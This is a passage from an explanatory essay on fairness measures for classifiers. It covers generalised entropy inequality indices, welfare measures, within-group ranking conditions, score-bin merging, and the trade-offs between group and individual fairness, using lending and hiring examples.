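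Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Proposition 3.3. Among the classifiers available to the lender that reach a required accuracy, let $\theta^*$ be the one with the lowest total inequality, breaking ties by the lowest between-group part. Let $\theta_\beta$ be any of these classifiers that has the lowest between-group part. If the between-group parts of $\theta^*$ and $\theta_\beta$ differ, then $\theta_\beta$ has more inequality than $\theta^*$ both within groups and in total.

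The between-group part of $\theta_\beta$ must be smaller than that of the classifier with the lowest total, since no available classifier has a lower between-group value. The total for $\theta_\beta$ must be higher, because otherwise $\theta_\beta$ would have been chosen as the classifier with the lowest total, at least on the tie-break. Its within-group part must therefore be larger, since the total is the sum of the two parts.

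The theorem compares $\theta_\beta$ only with the classifier that has the least total inequality, which is not what lenders normally train. Someone who starts from a classifier trained only for accuracy might be able to reduce both parts at once.

### Results on real data

The 2018 experiments used two standard datasets: COMPAS records of 5,786 defendants, and Adult census data on 44,434 people, used to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. Speicher and colleagues trained three common kinds of classifier, varied the share of people refused, and grouped people by sex and race together. For one of these, a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, total inequality reached nearly 0.6, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01.

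That contrast is less striking than it looks, because total inequality rose with the share refused, and 0.6 is roughly what the formula gives for refusing everyone. If everyone were refused, the roughly 55% of defendants who did not reoffend would have a benefit of 0 and the rest a benefit of 1, which makes the index $0.55/(2 \times 0.45)$, or 0.61. Training the same model for accuracy gave a total of 0.145.

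The between-group part can be small even when the gap between groups is large. The lender that accepted 50% of 20 women and 65% of 20 men fails the 80% rule. With acceptance as the benefit, its total inequality is 0.37, and the between-group part is less than 0.009, or about 2% of the total. A few large groups can hardly account for much of the variation among many individuals. Dividing people into finer groups never lowers the between-group part, which would equal the whole index if each group had one person. On the COMPAS data, combining sex, race and age increased its share.

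The paper also tests a bias mitigation method by training classifiers on the COMPAS data under an increasingly strict limit on the gap in false negative rates between white and other defendants. Inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily as the limit tightened, and at some settings total inequality was higher than with no limit. This was one method on one dataset, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

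In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) train classifiers using a way of measuring risk that is common in finance. Their method adds a penalty when the losses of some groups exceed the average, rather than forcing group rates to match. They ran it 100 times each on the Adult data and on US data about public health insurance, grouping people by sex and then by race. Compared with an ordinary linear classifier, it reduced the within-group part by about 3% (sex) and 5.5% (race) on the Adult data, and by 10% to 11% on the insurance data. Every method that directly constrained group rates increased the within-group part in every setting, though by less than half a percent on the insurance data.

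So closing a gap between groups needn't widen the spread within them. But some of the improvement may come from the new method's penalty on classifiers that do much worse on one label than on the other. This penalty can shift errors from false negatives to false positives, which lowers the index even if the total number of errors stays the same. With 20 errors of each kind among 100 people, the index is 0.2. With 10 false negatives and 30 false positives, it is 0.125.

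### What an anonymous index misses

These indices can't distinguish the three classifiers of 2017 if they use only the decisions. Let acceptance count as 1 and refusal as 0, and let $r$ be a group's acceptance rate. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squares is also $r$, and

$$I_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r}{r^2} - 1\right) = \frac{1-r}{2r}.$$

Once the rate $r$ is known, the index adds no information. Two classifiers with the same group rates have the same total, between-group part and within-group part, even if they accept different people. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't help, because the index is then $(r^{1-\alpha} - 1)/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$, which still depends only on the rate.

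Adjusting the benefit for the true label only postpones the problem. If $p$ is the share of a group's members who are false positives and $q$ the share who are false negatives, then

$$I_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1 + 3p - q}{(1 + p - q)^2} - 1\right].$$

Jin and colleagues write the index for $\alpha = 1$ in the same way, using only counts of errors. The lender with 20 female applicants could have accepted any of 2,025 sets of women without changing its group rates, and the women's index is 0.1 for each set.

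The blind spot has two causes. The index is anonymous, so it ignores who received which outcome, and decisions take so few values that there is little else to measure. An auditor can address the second cause by computing the index from each person's chance instead of the decision. Under the 2017 ensemble, the men's chances are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and their index is 0.5, while the women all have a chance of one half and their index is 0. Under $C_1$, both groups have an index of 0.5.

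Even then $C_1$ and $C_2$ get the same score, because a list of chances has no information about whether income or credit history is the better basis for a loan.

The result also depends on whether the auditor uses the chance $q_i$ itself or the label-adjusted version, $q_i - y_i + 1$. Here are the indices for the four women in the 2017 example, with a third classifier added that predicts perfectly, accepting only women 1 and 3, who would repay.

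| Classifier | Index of chances | Index of label-adjusted chances |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ensemble | 0 | 0.125 |
| Perfect prediction | 0.5 | 0 |

The ensemble is more equal than $C_1$ on both indices. But the first index is lowest when everyone has the same chance, and the second is lowest when everyone gets the outcome they deserve according to their label. An auditor has to decide which of these is the ideal before calculating either index.

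### Choosing the numbers

Critics can object that the benefit values of 0, 1 and 2 are arbitrary. Suppose one classifier's only errors among 100 people are 10 false positives, and another's are six false negatives. With Speicher and colleagues' values, the first has an index of 0.037 and the second 0.032, so the second counts as fairer. If a false positive counts as 1.5 instead of 2, the first classifier's index drops to 0.010 and the order reverses.

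Researchers have used different benefit values. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, set the benefit of a false positive at 1.5 in their classification experiment. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) keeps the index but gives every correct decision a 1 and every mistake a 0, so that at $\alpha = 2$ a group's inequality depends only on its accuracy. Speicher and colleagues say that the right values depend on the context and will sometimes be hard to determine. That seems fair, but it means a single reported score is of little use without a check on whether other reasonable values would give the same ranking.

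The parameter $\alpha$ is also a moral choice. It never changes which of two rates counts as more unequal when outcomes are plain acceptances and refusals, but it can change the ranking when outcomes are chances. Suppose four women have chances of $(0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ under one system and $(0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7)$ under another, with a mean of 0.4 in both.

| $\alpha$ | One woman nearly shut out | One woman favoured |
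|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.109 |

A low $\alpha$ gives more weight to the people who benefit least, and a high $\alpha$ to those who benefit most. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied recommender systems, where the benefit is the exposure that a seller or musician gets from appearing in users' recommendations. Their formula counts first place in a list as twice the exposure of third place. Across three real datasets, the ranking of methods from fairest to least fair often reversed as $\alpha$ changed. They also found methods with similar total inequality, where one method's inequality was mostly between groups and another's was mostly within them. They suggest reporting the index at several values of $\alpha$, along with the split between and within groups.

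Another objection is that the index rises merely because selection gets stricter. The formula $(1-r)/(2r)$ gives 0.06 when a lender accepts 90% of applicants, 0.5 when it accepts half and 4.5 when it accepts 10%. The rise correctly reflects that a scarcer benefit goes to fewer people, but a lender isn't treating its applicants less fairly just because it has little money to lend.

When the benefit is a person's chance of acceptance, the obvious way to make groups with different acceptance rates comparable is to divide the index by $(1-r)/(2r)$, its highest possible value at acceptance rate $r$. The result is 0 for a lottery that gives everyone the same chance and 1 for any deterministic classifier, however many people the lender accepts. The rescaled index therefore can't distinguish one deterministic classifier from another.

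### Mistakes that count as benefits

The label-adjusted index treats an undeserved loan as a gain, which can make a bad classifier look fair. Speicher and colleagues give the example of a large pool of applicants who look identical to the lender, 10% of whom would repay. Refusing them all is right 90% of the time and gives an index of 0.056. Accepting them all is right only 10% of the time, but the index falls to 0.012 because 90% of applicants then have a benefit of 2 and the rest have 1. Speicher and colleagues show that the classifier with the lowest index can be arbitrarily less accurate than the most accurate one.

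Researchers usually avoid minimising the index on its own. Jin and colleagues minimise the number of errors while keeping the index below a cap, which rules out the absurd solutions. They prove that, with enough data, the value measured on a sample will probably be close to the true one. Their method doesn't settle whether an undeserved loan benefits a borrower who will go on to default.

It is also unclear whether the index measures unfairness or just error. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argued in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025) that fairness always involves a comparison. A university that rejects an applicant who later graduates elsewhere with distinction may only have made a mistake. The applicant's complaint of unfairness becomes much more convincing if the university accepted a friend from the same school with lower grades. The label-adjusted index compares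 people mostly by the errors made about them, and a classifier that makes no errors always scores zero.

### Giving the two parts different weights

Adding within-group and between-group inequality together treats a unit of each as equally bad. Many people would disagree, since a gap between racial groups may reflect discrimination in a way that a gap between two members of one group does not. Ignoring within-group inequality is no better, because that inequality may come from unrecorded disadvantages.

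Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, offer a compromise for incomes. They work with two levels of aversion to inequality, $\omega$ within groups and $\beta$ between groups, where $\beta$ is at least as large as $\omega$. For $n$ groups of $m$ people each, with $x_{jk}$ the income of person $k$ in group $j$, welfare is

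$$W = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} x_{jk}^{1-\omega}\right)^{\frac{1-\beta}{1-\omega}}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\beta}}.$$

The inner sum combines the incomes in each group into one representative income, which is lower when the group is more unequal. The outer sum combines these representative incomes in the same way. Dividing $W$ by the mean income and subtracting the result from 1 gives an inequality index.

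The formula also works for chances. Suppose two people have a chance of 0.2 and two have a chance of 0.8. If $\omega$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the index is 0.10 however the four people are divided into two groups of two. If $\beta$ is raised to 2, the index is still 0.10 when each group contains one person with each chance, but it is 0.36 when both low chances belong to women and both high ones to men. The formula therefore drops full anonymity, because the index can depend on which group each person belongs to, but members of the same group remain interchangeable.

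### Welfare instead of equality

All inequality indices give a perfect score when everyone is equally badly off, whether or not people are divided into groups. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this weakness with four models that assign benefits to five people. They propose a welfare measure instead, the average of $b_i^s$, where the power $s$ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller $s$ gives more weight to people with low benefits. The last two columns show the inequality index with $\alpha = 2$ and the welfare measure with $s = 1/2$.

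| Model | Benefits | Inequality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.047 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 0 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.016 | 0.996 |

Four of the five people are clearly better off under D than under A, and the fifth loses only 0.02. A is better on inequality alone, but the welfare measure ranks D higher. When two models have the same mean benefit, the welfare measure always ranks the more equal one higher, so it still penalises inequality.

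The justification comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed judging social arrangements from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position one will hold in society. Heidari and colleagues imagine a cautious person who will be one of the people affected by the model's decisions but doesn't know which person. That person would want a high average benefit and a low risk of ending up near the bottom.

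The measure is also practical because a minimum level of welfare is easy to impose during training. In experiments on COMPAS data and on crime rates in US communities, raising this minimum consistently lowered inequality but also reduced accuracy. Because welfare is highest when everyone gets the beneficial outcome, the measure needs something to balance it, as the label-adjusted index does.

Welfare is no improvement for the 2017 problem, however. The measure is anonymous, and when benefits are 0 or 1 the power $s$ has no effect, so welfare equals the acceptance rate. Nor does the veil of ignorance give a reason to prefer the ensemble. Someone who knows only that she will be one of the four women has a one-half chance of a loan under both $C_1$ and the ensemble, so she has no reason to prefer either, however cautious she is. One could instead apply the power to the women's chances, which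 at $s = 1/2$ gives 0.71 for the ensemble and 0.5 for $C_1$. But that treats an even spread of chances as valuable in itself, which aversion to risk doesn't justify.

### Measures that identify who is harmed

Ben-David and colleagues abandon anonymity altogether. In their framework, a violation of individual fairness must come with an evidence set, a small set of people for whom the decisions prove the violation regardless of what happened to everyone else. The definition of fairness must also specify which people in the set were mistreated. Equal group rates fail this test because adding or removing one person can turn a fair result into an unfair one.

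One of several scores that follow from this idea is the share of people who can point to some evidence set in which they are mistreated. Suppose the four women of 2017 are similar enough to deserve the same treatment. Under $C_1$, women 3 and 4 can each point to woman 1, who got a loan, so half the women are mistreated. Under $C_2$, the share is also half, but the mistreated are women 1 and 2. Under the ensemble, no woman is mistreated if we compare their chances of getting a loan. An auditor can calculate the score separately for men and women to see whether mistreatment is more common in one group, and can still identify the people mistreated.

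The scores can differ widely. If a lender accepts one of 100 similar applicants, 99% are mistreated by the first score. Another score measures the smallest share of decisions that would have to change to make the outcome fair. Here it is 1%, because the lender would only have to withdraw the one loan. That change would make one person worse off and help nobody, so a low score of this kind can encourage lenders to equalize outcomes by taking benefits away.

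Like the metric of Dwork and colleagues, these scores depend on knowing who is similar to whom, or who is better qualified than whom. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't show whether a standard of comparison suits a particular problem.

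## Ranking members of a group by their qualifications

A lender usually has some idea of who is better qualified, because its score estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. This allows another notion of fairness within a group: a lender treats women fairly among themselves if it never passes over one woman for a less qualified one. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, give this idea an exact form. Let $p_i$ be person $i$'s probability of repaying. Within each group, leaving ties aside,

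$$p_i > p_j \quad \text{for every accepted member } i \text{ and every refused member } j.$$

A single pair of women ranked in the wrong order violates the condition, which Baumann and colleagues call within-group fairness. It is unrelated to the within-group part of Speicher and colleagues' index, which measures how unequal the members' benefits are.

### Three standards and five applicants

Suppose five women apply to a lender that has money for two loans.

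| | Anna | Beth | Clara | Dora | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of repaying | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Would in fact repay | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The next table compares five ways of choosing. Both indices are the generalised entropy index at $\alpha = 2$, the first calculated from the women's chances and the second from their label-adjusted chances. The last column counts the pairs in which the better qualified woman has the lower chance.

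| Who gets the loans | Index of chances | Index of label-adjusted chances | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Beth | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Anna and Clara | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Dora and Emma | 0.75 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Two names drawn from all five | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two names drawn from Anna, Beth and Clara | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |

The lender should draw from all five names if chances should be equal, but choose Anna and Clara, the two who would repay, if benefits should be equal. But the lender can't know in advance who would repay, and Beth can object to Clara being chosen over her because she was the better prospect on the information available. The ranking standard supports her objection. It also separates Anna and Beth from Dora and Emma, which the index of chances can't do.

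The two lotteries pass only because equal chances don't count as a reversal. If an auditor tested the decisions instead of the chances, a draw from all five names would satisfy Baumann and colleagues' condition only if it picked Anna and Beth, which has a probability of one in ten.

People who work in hiring seem to want a mixture of ranking and equal chances. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) combines interviewees' views into one definition of fairness, in which all qualified candidates for a job have the same probability of coming to a recruiter's attention. If "qualified" means a probability of at least 0.5, this is the same as the draw from Anna, Beth and Clara. The study also raises the questions of what makes a candidate qualified and who decides. The answers matter here because a cut-off of 0.6 would reduce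 Clara's chance from two thirds to zero.

In the 2017 example, half of the women with a high income would repay, and so would half of the women with a long credit history. If the lender knows nothing else about them, all four women are equally qualified, so $C_1$, $C_2$ and the ensemble all pass the ranking test.

### A calibrated score can rank women backwards

Baumann and colleagues' condition takes the probabilities as given. But a score can be accurate for the population as a whole and still rank the members of one group in the wrong order. In *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied this problem for employers who use a score to shortlist candidates. Earlier work had proved that if a score is calibrated, a simple threshold gives the smallest shortlist that contains, on average, a required number of qualified people. Calibration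 therefore seemed to be all that a screening tool needed.

Okati and colleagues propose a further condition, within-group monotonicity. Write $S$ for the score, $A$ for the group and $Y = 1$ for a qualified candidate. For every group $g$ and any two scores $s < t$ that occur in it,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=g) \le P(Y=1 \mid S=t, A=g).$$

Suppose a tool gives 200 candidates one of two scores, 0.4 or 0.6. Women are 20% of the people at each score.

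| Score | Qualified women | Qualified men | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 40 of 100 |
| 0.6 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 60 of 100 |

The score is calibrated, since 40% of the people who score 0.4 are qualified, as are 60% of those who score 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the employer shortlists half of the women and half of the men, so demographic parity holds. But only 8 of the 20 women it shortlists are qualified, compared with 12 of the 20 it rejects. The true positive rate is 40% for women and 65% for men, but an auditor who saw only that gap couldn't tell whether the employer had set too high a bar for women or had picked the wrong women.

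A model can easily learn such a pattern if most of its training data come from men. The pattern would also arise in Dwork and colleagues' example of a minority that steers its best students towards different subjects. The model learns which subjects talented people in the majority take, and then gives the minority's best students low scores.

A score can even rank the members of every group in the wrong order. Suppose that women are 80% of the people who score 0.4 and 20% of those who score 0.6. Among women, 30% are qualified at the lower score and 20% at the higher one. Among men, the shares are 80% and 70%. The score is still calibrated over the whole population, because $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.6$. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses within each group.

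Calibration within groups would rule all this out, but it requires more than a correct order. If 30% of women with the lower score and 50% of women with the higher score were qualified, the score would rank women correctly but overestimate all of them.

### Merging scores to restore the order

Okati and colleagues repair a calibrated score by merging some of its values, or bins. Everyone in a merged bin gets the same new score, the share of them who are qualified. The repair uses data on groups to decide which bins to merge, but the employer doesn't need to know a candidate's group to use the repaired score.

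In the example with 200 candidates, the only possible merger gives everyone a score of 0.5. That removes the reversal among women but also discards a correct ranking of the men. To get 60 qualified people on average, the employer must now shortlist 120 people at random instead of the 100 who scored 0.6. With the original scores, the employer could do better by shortlisting the 20 women who scored 0.4 and the 80 men who scored 0.6, who include 64 qualified people. But using the score differently for each sex would violate equal treatment.

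With more bins, the aim is to keep as many separate scores as possible. Okati and colleagues merge only neighbouring bins, because merging distant ones could reverse the order of candidates in the original score. This restriction also makes the problem manageable. They prove that finding the best way to merge arbitrary bins is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

An obvious method is to merge two neighbouring bins that are in the wrong order and repeat until no reversals remain. Statisticians call this pooling adjacent violators, and use it to find the rising sequence of values that best fits a set of data. However, it can merge too many bins when the aim is to keep as many separate scores as possible. The following example from Okati and colleagues, with numbers added, has three equally large bins, and women make up half of each.

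| Bin | Score | Qualified women | Qualified men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% |

A smaller share of women are qualified in bin 2 than in bin 1, so pooling merges those two bins. In the merged bin, 30% of women and 40% of men are qualified. But only 20% of men are qualified in bin 3, so pooling merges that bin too, leaving one score. A better solution leaves bin 1 alone and merges bins 2 and 3. The qualified shares then rise from 40% to 50% for women and from 20% to 40% for men, and the employer keeps two scores. Pooling misses this solution because it fixes the reversal between bins 1 and 2 by merging those two bins, without checking whether merging bins 2 and 3 would also fix it.

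Okati and colleagues' algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. For every stretch of neighbouring bins, it treats the stretch as one merged bin and finds the best way to divide up all the bins below. It only has to compare the stretch with the merged bin directly below, because the lower bins are already in order.

In the example, bin 2 can't be a separate bin above bin 1 because of the women, and bin 3 can't be a separate bin above a merger of bins 1 and 2 because of the men. A merger of bins 2 and 3 can be a separate bin above bin 1, so the algorithm keeps that division. Neighbouring bins can be merged in about 550 billion ways when there are 40 bins, but the algorithm's work grows only with the cube of the number of bins, which is 64,000 in this case.

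An employer can also allow small reversals. If the tolerance for women were 20 percentage points, the tool with two scores would need no repair, because the qualified share among women falls by exactly 20 points.

### How common the reversals are

Okati and colleagues tested all this on US census data covering about 3.2 million people, using employment as a stand-in for being qualified. They trained a standard model on 100,000 people to predict employment and used another 50,000 to calibrate the score. The model was right about 74% of the time.

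They counted a person as at risk if a smaller share of that person's own group was qualified at some higher score. With 15 score bins, more than 30% of people without US citizenship were at risk, but almost nobody born in the US was. As the scores became finer, the share of the population at risk rose from below 5% with 10 bins or fewer to above 12% with 40 bins, whether they grouped people by citizenship, race, gender or disability. They suggest that a more accurate score may therefore reduce fairness within groups.

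An employer passes over a person at risk only if its threshold falls between the two scores, so not everyone at risk is harmed. Some of the reversals may also be noise. A group that made up 5% of the 50,000 people would have about 170 members in each of 15 bins, but only about 60 in each of 40. With 60 people, the measured share of qualified members can easily be six percentage points off, which is enough to reverse neighbouring bins by chance. The study found most of its reversals in small groups and when scores were divided into many bins. The theory behind the algorithm assumes that the true shares are known, though Okati and colleagues say it can be adapted to estimates with limited errors.

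When the task was to find at least five qualified people, on average, in pools of 100, the repair made the shortlists only slightly longer. Calibration within groups was much harder to reach, and in most of the experiments no merger of neighbouring bins achieved it exactly.

A longer shortlist means more interviews. Okati and colleagues defend this as shifting the burden of a poor classifier from the applicants to the employer. They add that if the repair leaves very few distinct scores, the employer should perhaps stop using the classifier.

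### Keeping the order of an earlier model

A fairness constraint can itself rank members of a group in the wrong order. *Within-group fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) gives the example of a college whose model, trained without a constraint, would admit one woman and reject another. When the college retrains the model to equalise acceptance rates between men and women, the model rejects the first woman and admits the second. The first woman can complain that the college reversed her ranking against another woman, although the constraint only concerned women relative to men.

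Their definition compares the two models. For each group, let $u$ be the share of members whom only the constrained model accepts, and $d$ the share whom only the unconstrained model accepts. The constrained model passes if

$$\min(u, d) < \delta \quad \text{in every group,}$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. A model may move many women up or many women down, but it may not do both. A stricter version applies when a constraint has an obvious direction. If women have the lower acceptance rate, almost no women should lose a place and almost no men should gain one.

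This definition can miss cases where the constrained model accepts a less qualified member of the group over a better qualified one. For example, the unconstrained model might accept Anna and Beth, while the constrained model accepts Anna, Beth and Emma. Nobody loses a loan, so the constrained model satisfies the definition, even though Clara and Dora are better qualified than Emma. The unconstrained model refuses all three women, so its decisions don't rank them. Kim and colleagues' second definition, which applies to scores, avoids this problem by counting the pairs of group members that both models put in the same order.

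The experiments combined the usual fairness-constrained training with a penalty for breaking the order. On the Adult census data, a neural network trained only to equalise acceptance rates moved 99 of about 16,300 people against the intended direction. Adding the penalty reduced this to 46, with accuracy almost unchanged at 84%.

On the COMPAS data the problem was much larger. The constraint moved 14% of the worse affected group in the wrong direction, and the penalty reduced this only to 12%. When Kim and colleagues instead equalised the groups' average scores, the constrained network ranked 56% of pairs within a group in the same order as the unconstrained one, compared with about half for a random order. The penalty raised this agreement from 56% to 62% for the network and from 56% to 72% for a simpler linear model.

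A lender can preserve the order of members within each group by adjusting their scores after training, using a separate formula for each group that never reverses two members. Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets separate thresholds for each group, also preserves this order unless it has to randomise. Both methods require the lender to use each applicant's group when making decisions.

The definition also takes the unconstrained model's ranking as correct. If that model ranks women backwards, as the tool with two scores did, a constrained model that corrected the order would count as unfair. Okati and colleagues would count it as an improvement, because they compare scores with people's actual qualifications. Because reordering can be justified, a swap between two models is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of unfairness.

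### Refusing the best applicants to equalise a rate

Baumann and colleagues found a more extreme conflict between a group criterion and ranking. They asked which decisions earn a lender the most money while giving two groups the same positive predictive value, the share of accepted applicants who repay. In some cases, the most profitable way to do this is to apply an upper-bound threshold to one group, accepting everyone below a certain probability of repaying and refusing everyone above it. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), includes this work and cites the result as a case of tension between group fairness and individual fairness.

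For example, if the lender accepts all five women, it expects 50% to repay, the average of their probabilities. Suppose it needs a repayment rate of 40% to match the men. Refusing Emma or Dora would raise the rate, so the lender has to refuse Anna, which leaves four women with an average probability of exactly 0.4. In general, when the required rate is below the share of the whole group that would repay, a lender that wants to make as many loans as possible must lend first to those least likely to repay and work upwards.

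A lender might accept such a low rate because a higher one would lose it business in the other group. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so without a fairness constraint the lender accepts anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.3. On average, 39% of one group would repay and 60% of the other.

| | Groups of equal size | Second group one tenth as large |
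|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the group with 39% | above 0.44 | above 0.37 |
| Accepted in the group with 60% | above 0.08 | below 0.84 |
| Predictive value in both groups | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Only the size of the second group differs between the two columns. When the second group is small, the lender protects its profit on the large group by keeping the large group's threshold low, then makes worse choices in the small group to match. In the small group, it denies loans to people who are almost certain to repay and lends to people who are almost certain to default.

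A regulator could ban this by requiring that better qualified members never have a lower chance of acceptance than less qualified members of their group. The lender would then need a predictive value of at least 0.60, because a selection that respects the order can't do worse than accepting everyone. To reach that value, it would have to refuse applicants in the large group with probabilities between 0.37 and 0.44, so ranking the small group correctly would harm people in the large one.

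Not all group criteria carry this risk. If a lender must equalise acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, the most profitable rule is a minimum score for each group, so no applicant is refused while a lower-scoring member of the same group is accepted. The risk arises when the lender must equalise predictive values or false omission rates, which measure the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

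Requiring both of these to match, a criterion known as sufficiency, makes some disorder unavoidable in all but one group, apart from an exceptional coincidence. Let $p$ be the share of a group that would repay, $v$ its predictive value, $w$ its false omission rate and $r$ its acceptance rate. Then

$$p = r v + (1-r) w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{p - w}{v - w}.$$

With $v = 0.8$ and $w = 0.2$, the acceptance rate must be one half in a group where half would repay, and one third in a group where 40% would repay. But a minimum score that produces the required predictive value will rarely produce the required acceptance rate too. The lender then has to depart from the ranking by score, for instance by tossing a coin for each applicant above some score. As a result, some applicants are rejected while others who are less likely to repay are accepted.

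These proofs concern a lender that maximises profit and treats its probabilities as exact. The upper-bound threshold appeared only in simulated data. Baumann and colleagues also analysed COMPAS records, where the best rules under equal predictive values all set ordinary minimum scores, although they note that one would have switched to a maximum score if the non-white group had been much smaller. An automated search for the most profitable rule that meets a legal target might not flag a rule that refuses the safest borrowers, though a human loan officer would presumably notice it.

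### Quotas and the order within overlapping groups

Committees and universities often reserve places for particular groups. If the groups don't overlap, this causes no problem for ranking, since the best choice is the top members of each. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, show that quotas on several traits at once can cause problems.

| | White | Black | Asian |
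|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The committee needs two men, two women and at least one person of each race. Choosing A, B, G and K gives the highest possible total score, 373. This choice includes the two best men and the two best white candidates, but leaves out the two best women and the best Black and Asian candidates. Choosing A, C, E and K instead lowers the total by one point and includes the best woman and a top-scoring Black candidate, though it leaves out B.

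Yang and colleagues measure such violations in each group by dividing the lowest score among its accepted members by the highest score among its refused members. A ratio of 1 or more means that no refused member scored higher than an accepted one, and the table caps the ratio at 1.

| Committee | Men | Women | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, G, K | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
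| A, C, E, K | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |

The ratio depends on only two people per group, so it barely changes for women, even though their best candidate now gets a seat. For each accepted member, a second measure divides the total score of accepted members at or above that member's score by the total for all members at or above it. The group's value is the lowest result, which rises from 0.32 to 0.40 for women.

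Since some disorder is unavoidable, Yang and colleagues try to share it among the groups. Their method makes the worst-off group's value as high as possible, then the second worst-off group's, and so on. Among the committees that achieve those values, it picks the one with the highest total score. They worry most about groups with low average scores, which bear more of the disorder if the committee is chosen by total score alone.

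### When the ranking itself is biased

Every version of this standard needs a measure of who is better qualified, and that measure may be biased within a group as well as between groups. Even without bias, the ranking depends on what one chooses to measure. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, invent a set of university applicants and score each in three ways. These are the results for the four women.

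| Applicant | Grades and test scores | Predicted success in science and economics | Predicted success in the humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| f | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| k | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| o | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Each column has a different woman at the top and a different one at the bottom. A university that ranks the women perfectly by one column will rank them badly by another.

Real systems have used poor measures. Baumann's thesis describes a widely used American health algorithm that measured patients' need by the cost of their care, and so favoured white patients over Black patients. The same mistake would also affect the ranking within each group, because a patient who has trouble getting to a doctor costs less than an equally ill patient who doesn't. The thesis also describes an Austrian employment service whose algorithm gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people.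 A disabled woman would therefore tend to rank below other women as well as below men.

Within-group monotonicity doesn't protect against a biased label. Suppose 60% of disabled women and 60% of other women could do a job well, but because of employers' prejudice, 40% of the disabled women and 70% of the others have work. If the label is employment, a score that places every disabled woman below every other woman passes the monotonicity test. Treating disabled women as a separate group doesn't help, because the test doesn't compare groups with each other.

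Kim and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that historical bias in training data concerns differences between sensitive groups, not between individuals in the same group. They call this assumption "not too absurd" and leave it for further debate. The assumption is hard to accept for groups as broad as women or Black people, whose members also differ in class, disability and other traits that attract prejudice.

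Ranking is better defended as a demand for consistency. An employer that rejects a woman for her low score is treating that score as a measure of merit, so she can fairly object if it hired another woman who scored lower. Her objection is valid even if the measure is flawed. But this defence also narrows the standard, because an employer can apply a prejudiced measure consistently.

Employers can reduce the problem by choosing a measure that suits the job. Okati and colleagues suggest educational attainment for academic posts and years of experience for skilled trades. An employer that distrusts small differences in its score can also treat everyone within a wide band as equally qualified and choose among them by lottery. Wide bands help with random error, but not with a bias large enough to push a whole set of people, such as the disabled women, into a lower band.

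## Who gains and who loses when a gap between groups is closed

The lender that accepts 10 of 20 women and 13 of 20 men can equalise its acceptance rates by changing three decisions. It can accept three of the ten women it refused, refuse three of the 13 men it accepted, or combine the two. Changing the decisions for any three of these 23 people closes the gap, so there are 1,771 ways to do it. In 570 of them the lender makes exactly one more error than before, so these 570 solutions are equally accurate. Each of the 23 people has their decision changed in some of the 570 but not in all of them.

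Someone who uses a bias mitigation method usually sees the resulting accuracy and group rates, but not which people the method selected.

### Different methods change different decisions

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, looked at the people instead. They used five standard datasets, including the Adult census data, the COMPAS records, Dutch census data and records of credit card default (Credit). On each, they trained a neural network for accuracy alone, and then applied several mitigation methods. Five of the methods aim at equal acceptance rates:

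- Fair representations: rewrite the data before training so that they reveal less about each person's group.
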